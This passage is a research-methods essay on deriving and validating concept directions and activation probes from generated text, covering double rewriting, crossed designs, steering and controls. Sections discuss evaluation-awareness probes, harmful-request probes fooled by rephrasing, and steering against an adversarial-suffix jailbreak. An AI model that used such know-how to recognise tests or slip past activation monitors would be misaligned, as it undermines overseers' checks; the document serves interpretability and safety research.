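To test this on an attribute with a known effect, they chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. In one example, the original review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would therefore give an effect of −2 points for starting with a vowel, while comparing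 the two rewrites correctly gives 0. Across the dataset, the error from single rewrites grew as they added more typos, but the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the side effects of rewriting do not depend on which way the rewriter is changing the attribute, and if they add to the score independently of the attribute. Reber and colleagues applied the method only to scores, but a researcher could apply it to activations by averaging the difference in activations between the two rewrites of each text.

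For concept directions, the first assumption matters most. Suppose 10% of the honest stories written by people end with a moral, and 90% of the rewriter's stories do. With the effects from the worked example, comparing the originals with deceptive rewrites gives (1, 0.2) − (0, 1.8) = (1, −1.6), which has a cosine of only 0.53 with honesty. Comparing honest rewrites with deceptive ones gives (1, 1.8) − (0, 1.8) = (1, 0). But if the rewriter ends 90% of its honest versions with a moral and only 60% of its deceptive ones, the double rewrite gives (1, 1.8) − (0, 1.2) = (1, 0.6), the same biased direction as before.

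Double rewriting therefore cancels the rewriter's general habits, but not those that depend on the concept. When one generator writes both poles from scratch, the general habits already cancel, so the method adds little. It is most useful for texts written by people, because human plots and settings vary more than a generator's, and both poles can share them. Abdelwahab and colleagues followed a similar principle when they had GPT-4o write both versions of each sentence from an old book.

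The concept also has to be one that an edit can change. In the story about Petra, the bridge inspector, changing one sentence turns an honest report into an overclaim. But turning a story about grief into one about pride may require new events, and if the rewriter chooses them, it is likely to pick funerals and graduations again.

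## Testing the direction on text from other sources

Testing a direction on new texts from the same generator can't reveal the generator's biases, because the new texts share them. Almost every direction sorts such texts correctly, as Scherbakov and colleagues' directions did. This result shows that the sample used to find the direction was large enough.

Generated text also seems easier to classify than other text. Checkervarty trained high-stakes probes on one kind of generated conversation. Their AUROC was 0.98 on the other generated kinds but 0.80 on data from outside sources. Probes trained on one kind of outside data reached 0.87 on the other kinds of outside data, so better training texts might recover about 0.07 of the 0.18 drop. Much of the rest is probably because generated texts are unusually clear examples of their concept.

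The four tests below, ordered from most lenient to strictest, use text from other sources or text altered in a controlled way.

### Searching ordinary text

A researcher can rank a large collection of ordinary text by its score along the direction and read what comes out on top. Sofroniew and colleagues did this for their emotion vectors with web documents and chat logs, and published passages with the highest scores. Scherbakov and colleagues did it for all 1,036 of their pairs and counted the successes:

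1. They sampled 128,000 conversations with chatbots, using only the first message and reply, and 128,000 passages from web pages.
2. For each pole of each pair, they ranked the texts by their highest-scoring tokens and kept the top 128. This favours texts in which the concept appears briefly but strongly.
3. They marked the five tokens with the most extreme scores in each text, along with up to three tokens on either side.
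4. A judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, read the text and the definition of the pair. It accepted the text if at least one span marked for the intended pole clearly expressed that pole.

The judge accepted 49.1–54.1% of the candidates, depending on the subject model and the collection. In each of three model families, every pair had at least one accepted example, and at least 1,025 pairs had 16 or more from a single collection. Broad contrasts of style, such as formality versus casualness, produced the most examples, while specialised contrasts, such as safe memory access versus memory errors in code, produced the fewest.

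These results show that the vectors can find their concepts in text that nobody wrote for the purpose. But the judge saw only the top 0.1% of each ranking, so the results don't measure how often the vectors flag text that lacks the concept. Even a mediocre probe can look good in the top 0.1%. Suppose 5% of the texts contain a concept and a probe detects it with an AUROC of 0.75. If the scores of texts with and without the concept follow normal distributions with equal variance, about half of the top 0.1% will contain the concept. But if the researcher lowers the threshold to catch half of the texts with the concept, 87% of the flagged texts won't contain it.

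The acceptance rate also depends on how lenient the judge is. The judge was told which pole each span was supposed to express, and it accepted a text if it approved at least one span. If it wrongly approved 13% of spans, and all five spans in a text were marked for the intended pole, it would accept about half of the texts that don't contain the concept (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). To interpret a rate of 50%, a researcher needs to know how often the same judge accepts random texts with random spans marked, or texts that an unrelated vector ranked highly.

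A better version of this test would sample from the whole ranking. For example, the judge could label 200 texts from each tenth of the ranking without seeing their scores. Because each tenth contains the same number of texts, the resulting 2,000 judgments per pole can be used to estimate the AUROC and the rate of false alarms. The high-scoring texts that the judge rejects can also reveal the generator's biases. If many of the rejected texts for a loneliness direction are about the coast, the generator probably set too many of its stories about lonely characters in places like lighthouses.

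### Changing only the meaning

Texts retrieved by a search differ in many ways, so it's hard to tell what the direction responded to. A more controlled test keeps the wording almost constant and changes the meaning. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages from templates in which only a number varies. In one, a user reports taking Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and the number of milligrams ranges from a safe dose to a dangerous one. They recorded the activations just before the assistant's reply and found that the emotion vectors' scores changed with the dose. The other words stayed the same, so their frequencies can't explain the change.

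A direction for fear that partly represented large numbers would also score higher as the dose in a template increased. A researcher can check for this with a template in which a larger number is better news, such as "There are {X} minutes of air left in my tank", and another in which the number hardly matters.

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it. Each message generally scored high on the vector for its own emotion, but some of the wording may overlap with the generated stories. In the message for "desperate", the user has been unemployed for 18 months, has no savings and has just received an eviction notice. Several desperate characters in the stories also had money trouble, so a direction that represented money trouble would also score high on this message. A message from a climber whose rope is fraying would be a better test. All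 twelve messages also activated the "loving" vector. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the activations just before the assistant's reply, so they see this as consistent with its tendency to reply with empathy. It could also mean that the "loving" vector partly represents a warm, supportive style of writing.

A confounded direction can pass even a perfect template test. In the earlier worked example, where the generator's habit changed the direction from (1, 0) to (1, 0.6), adding the concept to a text still raises its score by 1. The test shows that the score depends on the concept, but not whether it also depends on other things. To check that, the researcher has to change the wording while keeping the meaning constant.

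Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes for malicious requests on text rewritten by GPT-4o. The probes had been trained on existing datasets rather than text generated for the purpose, but the problem described here applies to either. GPT-4o first replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless and kept the grammar and length the same, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes had been about 99% accurate on the original data, but they classified 63–92% of the harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions without changing their meaning, the probes classified 83–100% of the paraphrases as harmless. The results therefore depended heavily on phrasing that had nothing to do with harm. The probes also misclassified 40–80% of a set of safe questions with alarming words, such as "How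 to kill a Python process".

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. Their figures don't quite establish this, because accuracy measures only which side of a threshold a text falls on. Replacing the bomb with bread may have lowered the score a lot without taking it below the threshold. Researchers who run this test should report how much the score changes within each pair when the meaning changes and when only the wording changes. If rephrasing changes the score as much as removing the bomb does, the direction is badly confounded but still partly reflects harm.

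### Labelled data and a ceiling

Templates and edited prompts cover only the situations that someone thought of. Labelled data from outside sources is more varied and gives an overall error rate. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used such data to test probes trained entirely on text written by GPT-4o. The probes were trained to detect whether a conversation could lead to serious harm if the model got something wrong.

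Their first generated texts relied too heavily on particular words, so they had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and write messages about them in varied tones, lengths, styles and languages. They also removed the texts with the most telltale words. They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, social media posts about mental health and conversations with chatbots.

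The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out generated text but averaged 0.916 on the outside datasets. The share of pairs in which it scored a low-stakes conversation above a high-stakes one therefore rose from less than 1 in 100 to about 1 in 12. Even the lower AUROC overstates how well the probe works for uses that allow few false alarms. At a threshold with 1% false alarms, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations.

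A classifier based on word frequencies did much worse on the outside data than the probe, so the probe was using more than vocabulary. But the generator's vocabulary still affected the probe. McKenzie and colleagues wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand, and the probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors". It no longer did so when they removed the word "emergency". Phrases like "minor wound" could also lower the score of a serious situation. "Emergency" and "minor" were among the words that best separated the two poles in the generated texts.

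GPT-4o wrote the training texts and also labelled the test data. The probe may therefore have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes, and the test wouldn't show where that differs from anyone else's. To check GPT-4o's labels, the researchers labelled 20 examples from each dataset themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o on 87% and with each other on 78%, so its labels seem reasonable. They had also discarded every conversation that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, and the probe would probably do worse on those.

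An AUROC of 0.916 is hard to interpret by itself. It might fall short of 1 because the probe was trained on generated texts, or because the labels are too noisy for any probe to do better. To separate these explanations, Checkervarty trained the same kind of probe on the target data itself and used that probe's score as a ceiling. It split the target data into five parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four.

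The test data were four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets for high-stakes situations and ten new ones for harmful replies and instruction following. Each of the four generators wrote training texts from two prompts, a general one with only a definition and an example, and a detailed one that also described the kinds of conversation in the test data. The table shows the range of AUROC over the four generators with 590 generated examples.

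| Concept | General prompt | Detailed prompt | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.842–0.900 | 0.926–0.948 | 0.981 |
| Harmful reply | 0.871–0.894 | 0.857–0.907 | at least 0.984 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.665–0.789 | 0.710–0.932 | 0.980 |

The general prompt is the relevant one for a researcher who knows nothing about the text they will use the direction on. With this prompt, the average probe achieved 78% of the possible improvement over guessing for high-stakes situations and about 80% for harmful replies, but only 44% for instruction following. The shortfall comes from the training data, because a linear probe can separate the labelled texts almost perfectly (the ceilings are all about 0.98).

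More text from the same generator didn't always help. With the general prompt, the AUROC of instruction-following probes trained on Llama's texts fell from 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590, while the other three generators' probes improved over the same range. The probes trained on the larger sample may have fit Llama's habits more closely. A test on held-out text by Llama might have shown steady improvement instead.

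Most of Checkervarty's test sets for the two concepts about replies pair two replies to the same message, one with the concept and one without. This design is worth copying because a probe that only recognises the topic scores 0.5. In one of the four sets for harmful replies, the two classes were replies to different messages, and that set had the lowest average score with the detailed prompt, 0.736.

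The results are slightly optimistic for anyone without real data, because Checkervarty used a small labelled sample from the same outside sources to decide when to stop training each probe. The ceiling can also overstate how well a probe detects the concept, because a probe trained on the target data can learn that dataset's own confounds. In two of the test sets, the refusals come from a template, which a probe could learn to recognise. Language models wrote or rewrote some of the other replies, so the outside data also contains generators' habits.

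### Separating the concept from the format

A test on labelled real texts can miss a confound that occurs in both the real and the generated texts. Real texts about emergencies often contain the word "emergency", so a probe that relies on the word can do well on both sets. To find out whether the probe follows the concept or the word, a researcher needs texts that have one without the other. A crossed design provides them by including every combination of the concept and the suspected confound.

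*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* applies this design to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it or using it for real. Earlier work had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages. Benchmark questions have a distinctive format, often with lettered options, so these probes might have detected only the format. The paper uses four sets of prompts.

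| | Evaluation | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark about dialogues | Users' first messages to a chatbot |

Length was another possible cue, because the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the users' messages only 113. To remove it, the study divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of users' messages from each range. This gave 1,076 prompts of each type with similar lengths. The other two sets were matched less closely, with the rewritten messages slightly longer than the rest and the dialogue lines shorter.

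DeepSeek-V3 sorted users' messages by the kind of reasoning they needed and rewrote only the suitable ones in benchmark format. It was told to preserve the user's request, avoid any mention of a test and leave out the answer, but some rewrites included answers anyway. A probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before the answers were removed, and 94–95% afterwards. The generator's error had hidden much of the effect that the test was meant to measure, so test texts need the same screening as training texts.

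The study trained linear classifiers on activations from the last token of each prompt in Llama 3.1 8B. Single-contrast training used only benchmark questions and ordinary messages, as in earlier work. Paired training used all four sets, so each class included both formats. The last two columns give the share of each set that the classifier labeled as evaluation at layer 24. The second column comes from a simplified model, explained below.

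| Set of prompts | Score in the simplified model | Single-contrast training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format, evaluation | 5 | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual format, real use | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Benchmark format, real use | 4 | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual format, evaluation | 1 | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The single-contrast probe's average accuracy was 99.4% on the first two sets, which contain the combinations it was trained on, and 2.8% on the last two, which contain the others. The pattern was the same at every layer. Rewriting users' messages in a formal academic tone, but without the benchmark format, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout and not to formal language.

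The simplified model shows why this happens. Suppose evaluation adds (1, 0) to the activations and the benchmark format adds (0, 2). The difference in means between benchmark questions and ordinary messages is then (1, 2). The threshold is 2.5, halfway between the scores of the two training sets. Like the actual probe, this direction wrongly flags real use in benchmark format, which scores 4, and misses casual evaluation, which scores 1.

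With all four sets, the format cancels:

v = ½ [(benchmark evaluation − benchmark real use) + (casual evaluation − casual real use)]

Each term stands for the average activation on that set. In the simplified model, this gives (1, 0).

The study concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the single-contrast probe. The study trained the paired probe on 80% of the prompts and tested it on the other 20%, which came from the same four sources. A linear classifier with thousands of dimensions can usually separate any two of four distinct sources from the other two, so the probe may have learned to recognise each source. Its perfect score on casual evaluation is also suspicious, because the first line of a dialogue often gives a reader no reason to think that it comes from a test.

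A useful control would be to train a probe on a meaningless grouping, with benchmark evaluation and casual real use on one side and the other two sets on the other. If this probe also did well on held-out prompts, the success of paired training would mean little. The best test would use text from a new source for each of the four combinations. The study tested both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used to test models. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. The prompts' casual format explains the single-contrast probe's result, but a probe that had learned to recognise tests in general might have flagged a few.

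Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reused these prompts and asked 32 open models directly whether each one came from an evaluation. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but only 0.508 on the crossed prompts, largely because it judged them by their format. Some of this difficulty may come from the prompts. Testing people on the same prompts would help show how much information the prompts contain about whether they are tests.

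Nayan and colleagues also trained probes on a different set of prompts and found that the AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher after a language model reworded the prompts. They take this as evidence that the models represent evaluation independently of format. But rewording both poles is a weaker test than crossing, because the score can stay high if a topic or other cue distinguishes the poles and survives paraphrasing.

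For a generated dataset, the researcher can vary the concept independently of the habit that looked most suspicious in the earlier checks. Suppose the generator tends to make honest characters hesitate. In the stories about Petra, the bridge inspector, the researcher would add two unusual versions, one in which she firmly admits what she hasn't checked and one in which she nervously claims that all the supports are sound. Comparing these two is most informative. If the nervous version usually gets the higher honesty score, hesitation influences the direction more than honesty does.

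A generator may avoid or soften unusual combinations, so a person should read these texts. If several habits are suspect, crossing them with the concept one at a time is usually more practical.

### When no labelled real data exists

Researchers often generate texts because nobody has labelled real ones, so they may have nothing to use for the third test. But a test set can be much smaller than a training set and is often feasible to make. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o label existing conversations and checked only 120 of the labels by hand. A judge from a different model family than the generator would be safer, for the same reasons as in relabelling. The labels can also improve the probe. As few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting raised its performance, and the generated texts were still useful with 256.

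Random sampling finds too few examples of a rare concept. If one conversation in 1,000 contains the concept, a sample of 2,000 will have about two examples. The researcher can instead have the judge label the highest-scoring texts and a random sample of the rest, and weight the results by the size of each group. Adding texts found by a keyword search, or by a direction made from another generator's text, also helps, because a sample chosen only by the direction under test will contain few of the texts that direction misses.

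Some ordinary documents can be labeled by comparing them with a related document. To test a direction for overclaiming, a researcher could collect press releases about scientific papers and have a reader judge whether each claims more than the paper's abstract. A release and its abstract share a topic but differ in style, so the researcher should test whether the direction separates exaggerated releases from accurate ones, not releases from abstracts.

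Almost anyone can write a small test by hand. If a person writes 30 varied pairs of texts, where the two texts in each pair differ only in the concept, and the direction orders all 30 pairs correctly, its true accuracy on pairs like these is at least 90%, with 95% confidence (0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905). The pairs should include the unusual combinations from a crossed design and be written by someone who hasn't read many of the generated stories, since a writer who has may imitate them.

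The researcher can also apply the same method to a related concept that does have labelled data, and use the gap between generated and real text there as a rough guide to the gap for the original concept. This works only if the concepts are similar. In Checkervarty's results, the gap was much larger for instruction following than for harmful replies, so the gap for harmful replies would have been a poor guide to the gap for instruction following.

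Finally, a language model can search for failures. Checkervarty had four models write conversations meant to fool a probe, while GPT-5.1 judged the correct labels. The conversations that fooled it went into the training data, along with versions edited to have the opposite label. When the four models were given the concept and a description of the test data, ten rounds raised the AUROC for instruction following from 0.742 to 0.867. When they were given only the concept, it rose to 0.785, and the gains for the other two concepts were about 0.01. A researcher without real data can provide only the concept. The models can still expose particular faults, such as a probe that reacts to the word "emergency", but they are unlikely to invent situations that the original generator also left out.

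## Testing the direction by steering

The tests so far all read the direction while the subject model processes a text. A direction can pass every one of them without affecting what the model writes, because later layers may not use some of the information in the activations. Steering tests whether the direction affects the model's writing by adding it to the activations while the model runs.

A direction that detects a concept well may still steer the model poorly. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, difference in means and a trained probe detected concepts about equally well, but the probe's direction was less than half as effective for steering. Successful steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but not that the model normally relies on it, because strong steering can produce activations that no ordinary text would.

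### The habit moves along with the concept

Successful steering doesn't show that a direction is free of confounds, because the researcher adds the whole vector, including any confounds in it. In the earlier worked example, the direction (1, 0.6) is the concept's full effect plus 30% of the habit's. Suppose the habit is ending with a moral, and the researcher must add three times the vector to change the output visibly. That adds 90% of the habit's effect, so many steered answers will probably end with a moral. A researcher who checks only whether the answers express the concept will count them as successes.

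Some of the steered answers that Scherbakov and colleagues published seem to contain such extras. Qwen3-8B, steered towards overclaiming, called itself "the ultimate genius" and mentioned prestigious awards when a user asked why they should pick it over similar systems. This answer is a boast as well as an overclaim, whereas Petra, the bridge inspector, overclaims without boasting. Llama 3.1 8B, steered towards terseness, answered a question about an office policy with "I can't help with that", which is short but also a refusal. Steered towards formality, it wrote that trying a new food is essential to ensure that the food meets the required standards.

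Steering also makes the model use more of the stories' vocabulary. For each of 20 pairs, Scherbakov and colleagues listed the 20 words most characteristic of the concept's stories compared with its opposite's. These words made up 1.87% of Qwen's unsteered answers and 3.99% of its answers at the highest steering strength. The share rose for all 20 pairs, but the size of the rise correlated only weakly with the steering score (0.36).

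Part of this rise comes from the concept itself, since a model that admits an error will probably say "sorry" more often. To estimate that part, a researcher could ask the unsteered model to express the concept and count the same words in its answers. If steered answers use them far more often than prompted answers do, the direction probably represents the generator's wording as well as the concept.

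### Emotion vectors and preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their emotion vectors affect what Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They wrote 64 activities, such as formatting data into tables or helping someone defraud elderly people. The model chose between every two activities in both orders, which gave 4,032 comparisons.
2. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The ratings ran from 583 for the fraud to 2,465 for being trusted with something important.
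3. They asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly each emotion vector responded to the activity's name. The response of "blissful" had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings, and that of "hostile" had one of −0.74.
4. They repeated the comparisons while adding a vector to the activations for half of the activities. The other half served as controls.

Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, a gain of 212 points raises an activity's chance of winning from 50% to 77% against an opponent whose rating stays the same, and a loss of 303 points lowers it to 15%. Across 35 emotion vectors, a vector's original relationship with preference correlated with its steering effect at 0.85.

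The researchers compared the model's scores for the letters A and B, so no judge was involved. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the vectors affect the model's choices in the direction their valence suggests.

The steering result is weaker evidence that each vector represents the emotion it is named after. Suppose preference depends on the activations only through one direction, w. Adding a vector of fixed length then changes preference in proportion to the vector's cosine with w. If the activations for the activities vary about equally in every direction, the correlation between the vector's response and preference equals that cosine. The steering effect and the correlation would then agree for any set of vectors, including mislabelled ones. A "blissful" vector that really represented sunny weather would fit the pattern just as well if sunny weather also made activities more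 appealing.

A stricter test would compare emotions that are equally pleasant but should favour different activities. For example, "calm" should favour quiet activities more than "excited" does, and energetic ones less.

### Steering 1,035 pairs

Scherbakov and colleagues ran a much broader test. For each pair of concepts, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote prompts on the pair's theme that favoured neither pole, such as a request for a short post on whether people can change their socioeconomic circumstances. The researchers kept 24 prompts for each of 1,035 pairs. The model produced no usable prompts for the remaining pair, which concerned child sexual abuse material.

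They steered three models towards each pole, at every layer in the middle third of the model and at three strengths. At the highest strength, the push was half as long as a typical activation. The same gpt-oss-120b then gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept (c), staying relevant to the prompt (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any of the three is 0

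An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5, while a fluent and relevant answer without the concept gets 0. At the best layer and strength, the average was 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.18 for Gemma 2 9B. An average of 1.24 could mean that 62% of the answers got 2 and the rest got 0, or that most answers were mediocre.

The average score also reflects what the model would have written without steering. Llama's unsteered post already said that people can improve their circumstances through hard work and determination, and the post steered towards hardiness was much the same. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore also scored the unsteered answers against the same pole, and found that steering improved the average in all three models.

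At high strength, some answers became repetitive. The researchers flagged an answer if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. At the best layer and highest strength, they flagged 47.0% of Qwen's answers when steering towards the second-named pole of each pair, such as overclaiming, and 16.6% when steering towards the first. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 0.6%. When steered towards the second pole, Qwen improved most at the middle strength, so researchers should choose the strength separately for each model and pole.

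The fluency score is needed because broken text can still express a concept. In a smaller test in seven languages, with much stronger steering, the judge found the concept in only one of 20 pairs at the two higher strengths. That pair was about using the first person, and its answers had broken down into a repeated "I".

None of the three scores penalises an extra habit, so an answer that expresses the concept, stays on topic and reads well gets full marks even if it also boasts or ends with a moral.

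### When language models write and score the test

In both large steering tests, language models wrote the training texts and also scored the results.

| | Scherbakov and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Concept descriptions | The researchers, with help from language models | Mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini |
| Positive texts | Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4o mini |
| Negative texts | The same two models | The subject model |
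| Test prompts | gpt-oss-120b | An existing collection of instructions |
| Scores | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o mini |

This is circular if the judge has the same stereotyped idea of the concept as the generator. In the worked example, a push of length 1 along the true concept is (1, 0), and one along the confounded direction is (0.86, 0.51). A judge that scores only the concept gives them 1 and 0.86. But if the judge also treats the habit as a sign of the concept and adds half of the second coordinate, the scores are 1 and 1.11, so the confounded direction scores higher than the true one.

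AXBENCH, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is more exposed to this problem because GPT-4o mini both wrote the positive texts and judged the steered answers. Its detection test treats the labels of the generated texts as correct. If GPT-4o mini misunderstood a concept, a direction that reproduced the misunderstanding would score well at both detection and steering.

The negative texts add another confound because they are Gemma's ordinary answers. A difference in means therefore contains the general difference between GPT-4o mini's writing and Gemma's as well as the concept. Steering could then make Gemma write more like GPT-4o mini, which also scores its output. The negative texts also include a mix of text, code and mathematics, while the positive texts for a concept come from only one of these genres.

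Wu and colleagues asked the judge for each of the three scores in a separate call because, when they asked for all three at once, it tended to overlook a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. They also asked the judge to explain each score before giving it, which worked significantly better than asking for the score alone. For each concept, they chose the best of 14 steering strengths on five instructions and tested it on five others, so a lucky choice couldn't inflate the result.

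The table shows averages over two sizes of Gemma 2, with two layers each.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model to detect or express the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| A direction trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| One latent of a sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Trained probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

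Asking for the concept in a prompt worked far better than steering with any direction. GPT-4o mini wrote those prompts too, which may have helped, but this probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Comparisons between directions are more reliable, because the same judge scored all of them and those that needed training texts used the same ones. The probe's poor result fits the earlier finding that the direction that best separates texts can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

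Difference in means scored 0.239 in AXBENCH and about 1.2 in the tests of Scherbakov and colleagues, but the two scores aren't comparable. AXBENCH used general instructions and narrow concepts, so a model might have to fit references to rental services into an explanation of natural selection. Scherbakov and colleagues used prompts on each pair's own theme, where the concept fits more easily.

### Steering outside the training distribution

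A steering test can be too easy if its prompts resemble the texts used to compute the vector. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) computed vectors from the multiple-choice questions of Perez and colleagues and used them to steer Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Moderate steering shifted the answers as intended on held-out questions from the same sets.

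They then created 540 new questions in the style of real requests, some with two options and some open-ended. Llama 3 70B scored the answers for the intended behaviour and coherence. Steering made no obvious difference when averaged over the behaviours.

One possible explanation for this result is that the vectors mostly represent choosing an option in that kind of question, since they came from the activations at the answer's letter. The judge, which was the same model as one of the two subject models, may also have missed real changes. To check the judge, a researcher can include answers from a model prompted to show the behaviour. If the judge doesn't score these higher, its scores are only weak evidence that steering had no effect.

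Other vectors have worked outside their training format. Scherbakov and colleagues used vectors computed from stories to change chat answers, and Sofroniew and colleagues used vectors computed from stories to change choices between activities. More varied training texts may help, but these projects differ in too many ways to show that.

Hao and colleagues also measured the damage steering did to unrelated abilities, and found that vectors from more examples did less harm. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, steering with a vector from one pair of texts lowered the larger model's score by 60%, compared with about 8% for a vector from 89 pairs.

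### Controls and what they rule out

A steering effect can come from the concept, from a writing habit of the generator that the direction also captures, from general damage to the model, or from how the judge scores the output. Testing these explanations requires different controls.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Any push of this size would have the same effect | Habits in the direction |
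| Directions for unrelated concepts | Something common to all the directions causes the effect | Habits specific to this concept |
| A direction for the suspected habit | That habit alone explains the effect | Habits that nobody suspects |
| A judge from another model family | The effect depends on one family's preferences | Stereotypes that many models share |
| Human ratings | Only language models see the concept in the answers | Habits that people also take for the concept |
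| An outcome that needs no judge | The effect exists only in a judge's scores | Other causes of the same outcome |

Scherbakov and colleagues compared their main steering results only with unsteered answers, but used random directions in an experiment on jailbreaks. The jailbreak adds a string of seemingly meaningless characters to a harmful request to make the model comply. The researchers chose the five safety-related directions that the jailbreak had shifted most and added each at the last token of the prompt. A separate model, trained for this purpose, scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The table shows averages over 520 requests at the highest strength.

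| Steering | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.340 | 0.101 |
| Random directions | 0.377 | 0.332 | 0.103 |
| Towards safety | 0.079 | 0.201 | 0.091 |
| Away from safety | 0.549 | 0.363 | 0.110 |

In Qwen, random directions produced a third of the reduction that the safety directions did (0.150 versus 0.448), perhaps because any large push disrupts such a finely tuned attack. Without this control, readers would have attributed the whole reduction to the safety directions. Reversing the direction is a useful second check, because general damage should reduce harmful answers whichever way the push goes, and the safety directions reduced them only when the push went one way.

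Random directions are a lenient control, however, because a model may dampen a push along them more than a push of the same size along a meaningful direction. Scherbakov and colleagues measured this dampening in Qwen3-8B by making small pushes and recording the response of the MLP, one of the two main components of each layer. In one of the earlier layers, the MLP cancelled about 34% of a push along a typical random direction but only 19% of one along a typical concept vector.

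Directions for unrelated concepts avoid this problem. They also contain whatever the dataset puts into every direction, such as the difference between GPT-4o mini's writing and Gemma's in AXBENCH. If the direction for nostalgia raises the score for calm as much as the direction for calm does, the shared part probably causes the effect. The researcher should choose concepts whose directions have a low cosine similarity to the one being tested. In Qwen, the direction for warmth versus coldness has a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the one for empathy versus indifference, so steering with one should affect the score for the other.

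To test whether a suspected habit of the generator explains a steering result, the researcher steers with the habit's direction alone, and then with the concept direction after projecting the habit out. For honesty about limits, the obvious habit to test is hesitation. If the hesitation direction raises honesty scores as much as the honesty direction does, and the honesty direction has little effect after hesitation is projected out, then hesitation probably explains the result.

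The judge is easy to replace, because a second model can score the same answers. Human raters are slower, but they can describe differences that the scores above don't measure, which may include habits that nobody thought to test. A rater can be shown a steered and an unsteered answer to the same prompt in random order, then asked to choose the one that expresses the concept more and describe any other difference. With 100 such pairs, a rater who was guessing would pick the steered answer 59 or more times less than 5% of the time.

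An outcome that needs no judge can be as simple as which of two activities the model chooses. For overclaiming, a researcher could give the model an inspection report that covers four of a bridge's six supports and ask it to list the supports the inspector found sound. A program can count how often the list includes an unchecked support. Steering towards overclaiming should raise this number, and steering towards honesty should lower it without making the model leave out supports the inspector did check. If the model also leaves those out, steering has made it more cautious in general or less accurate.
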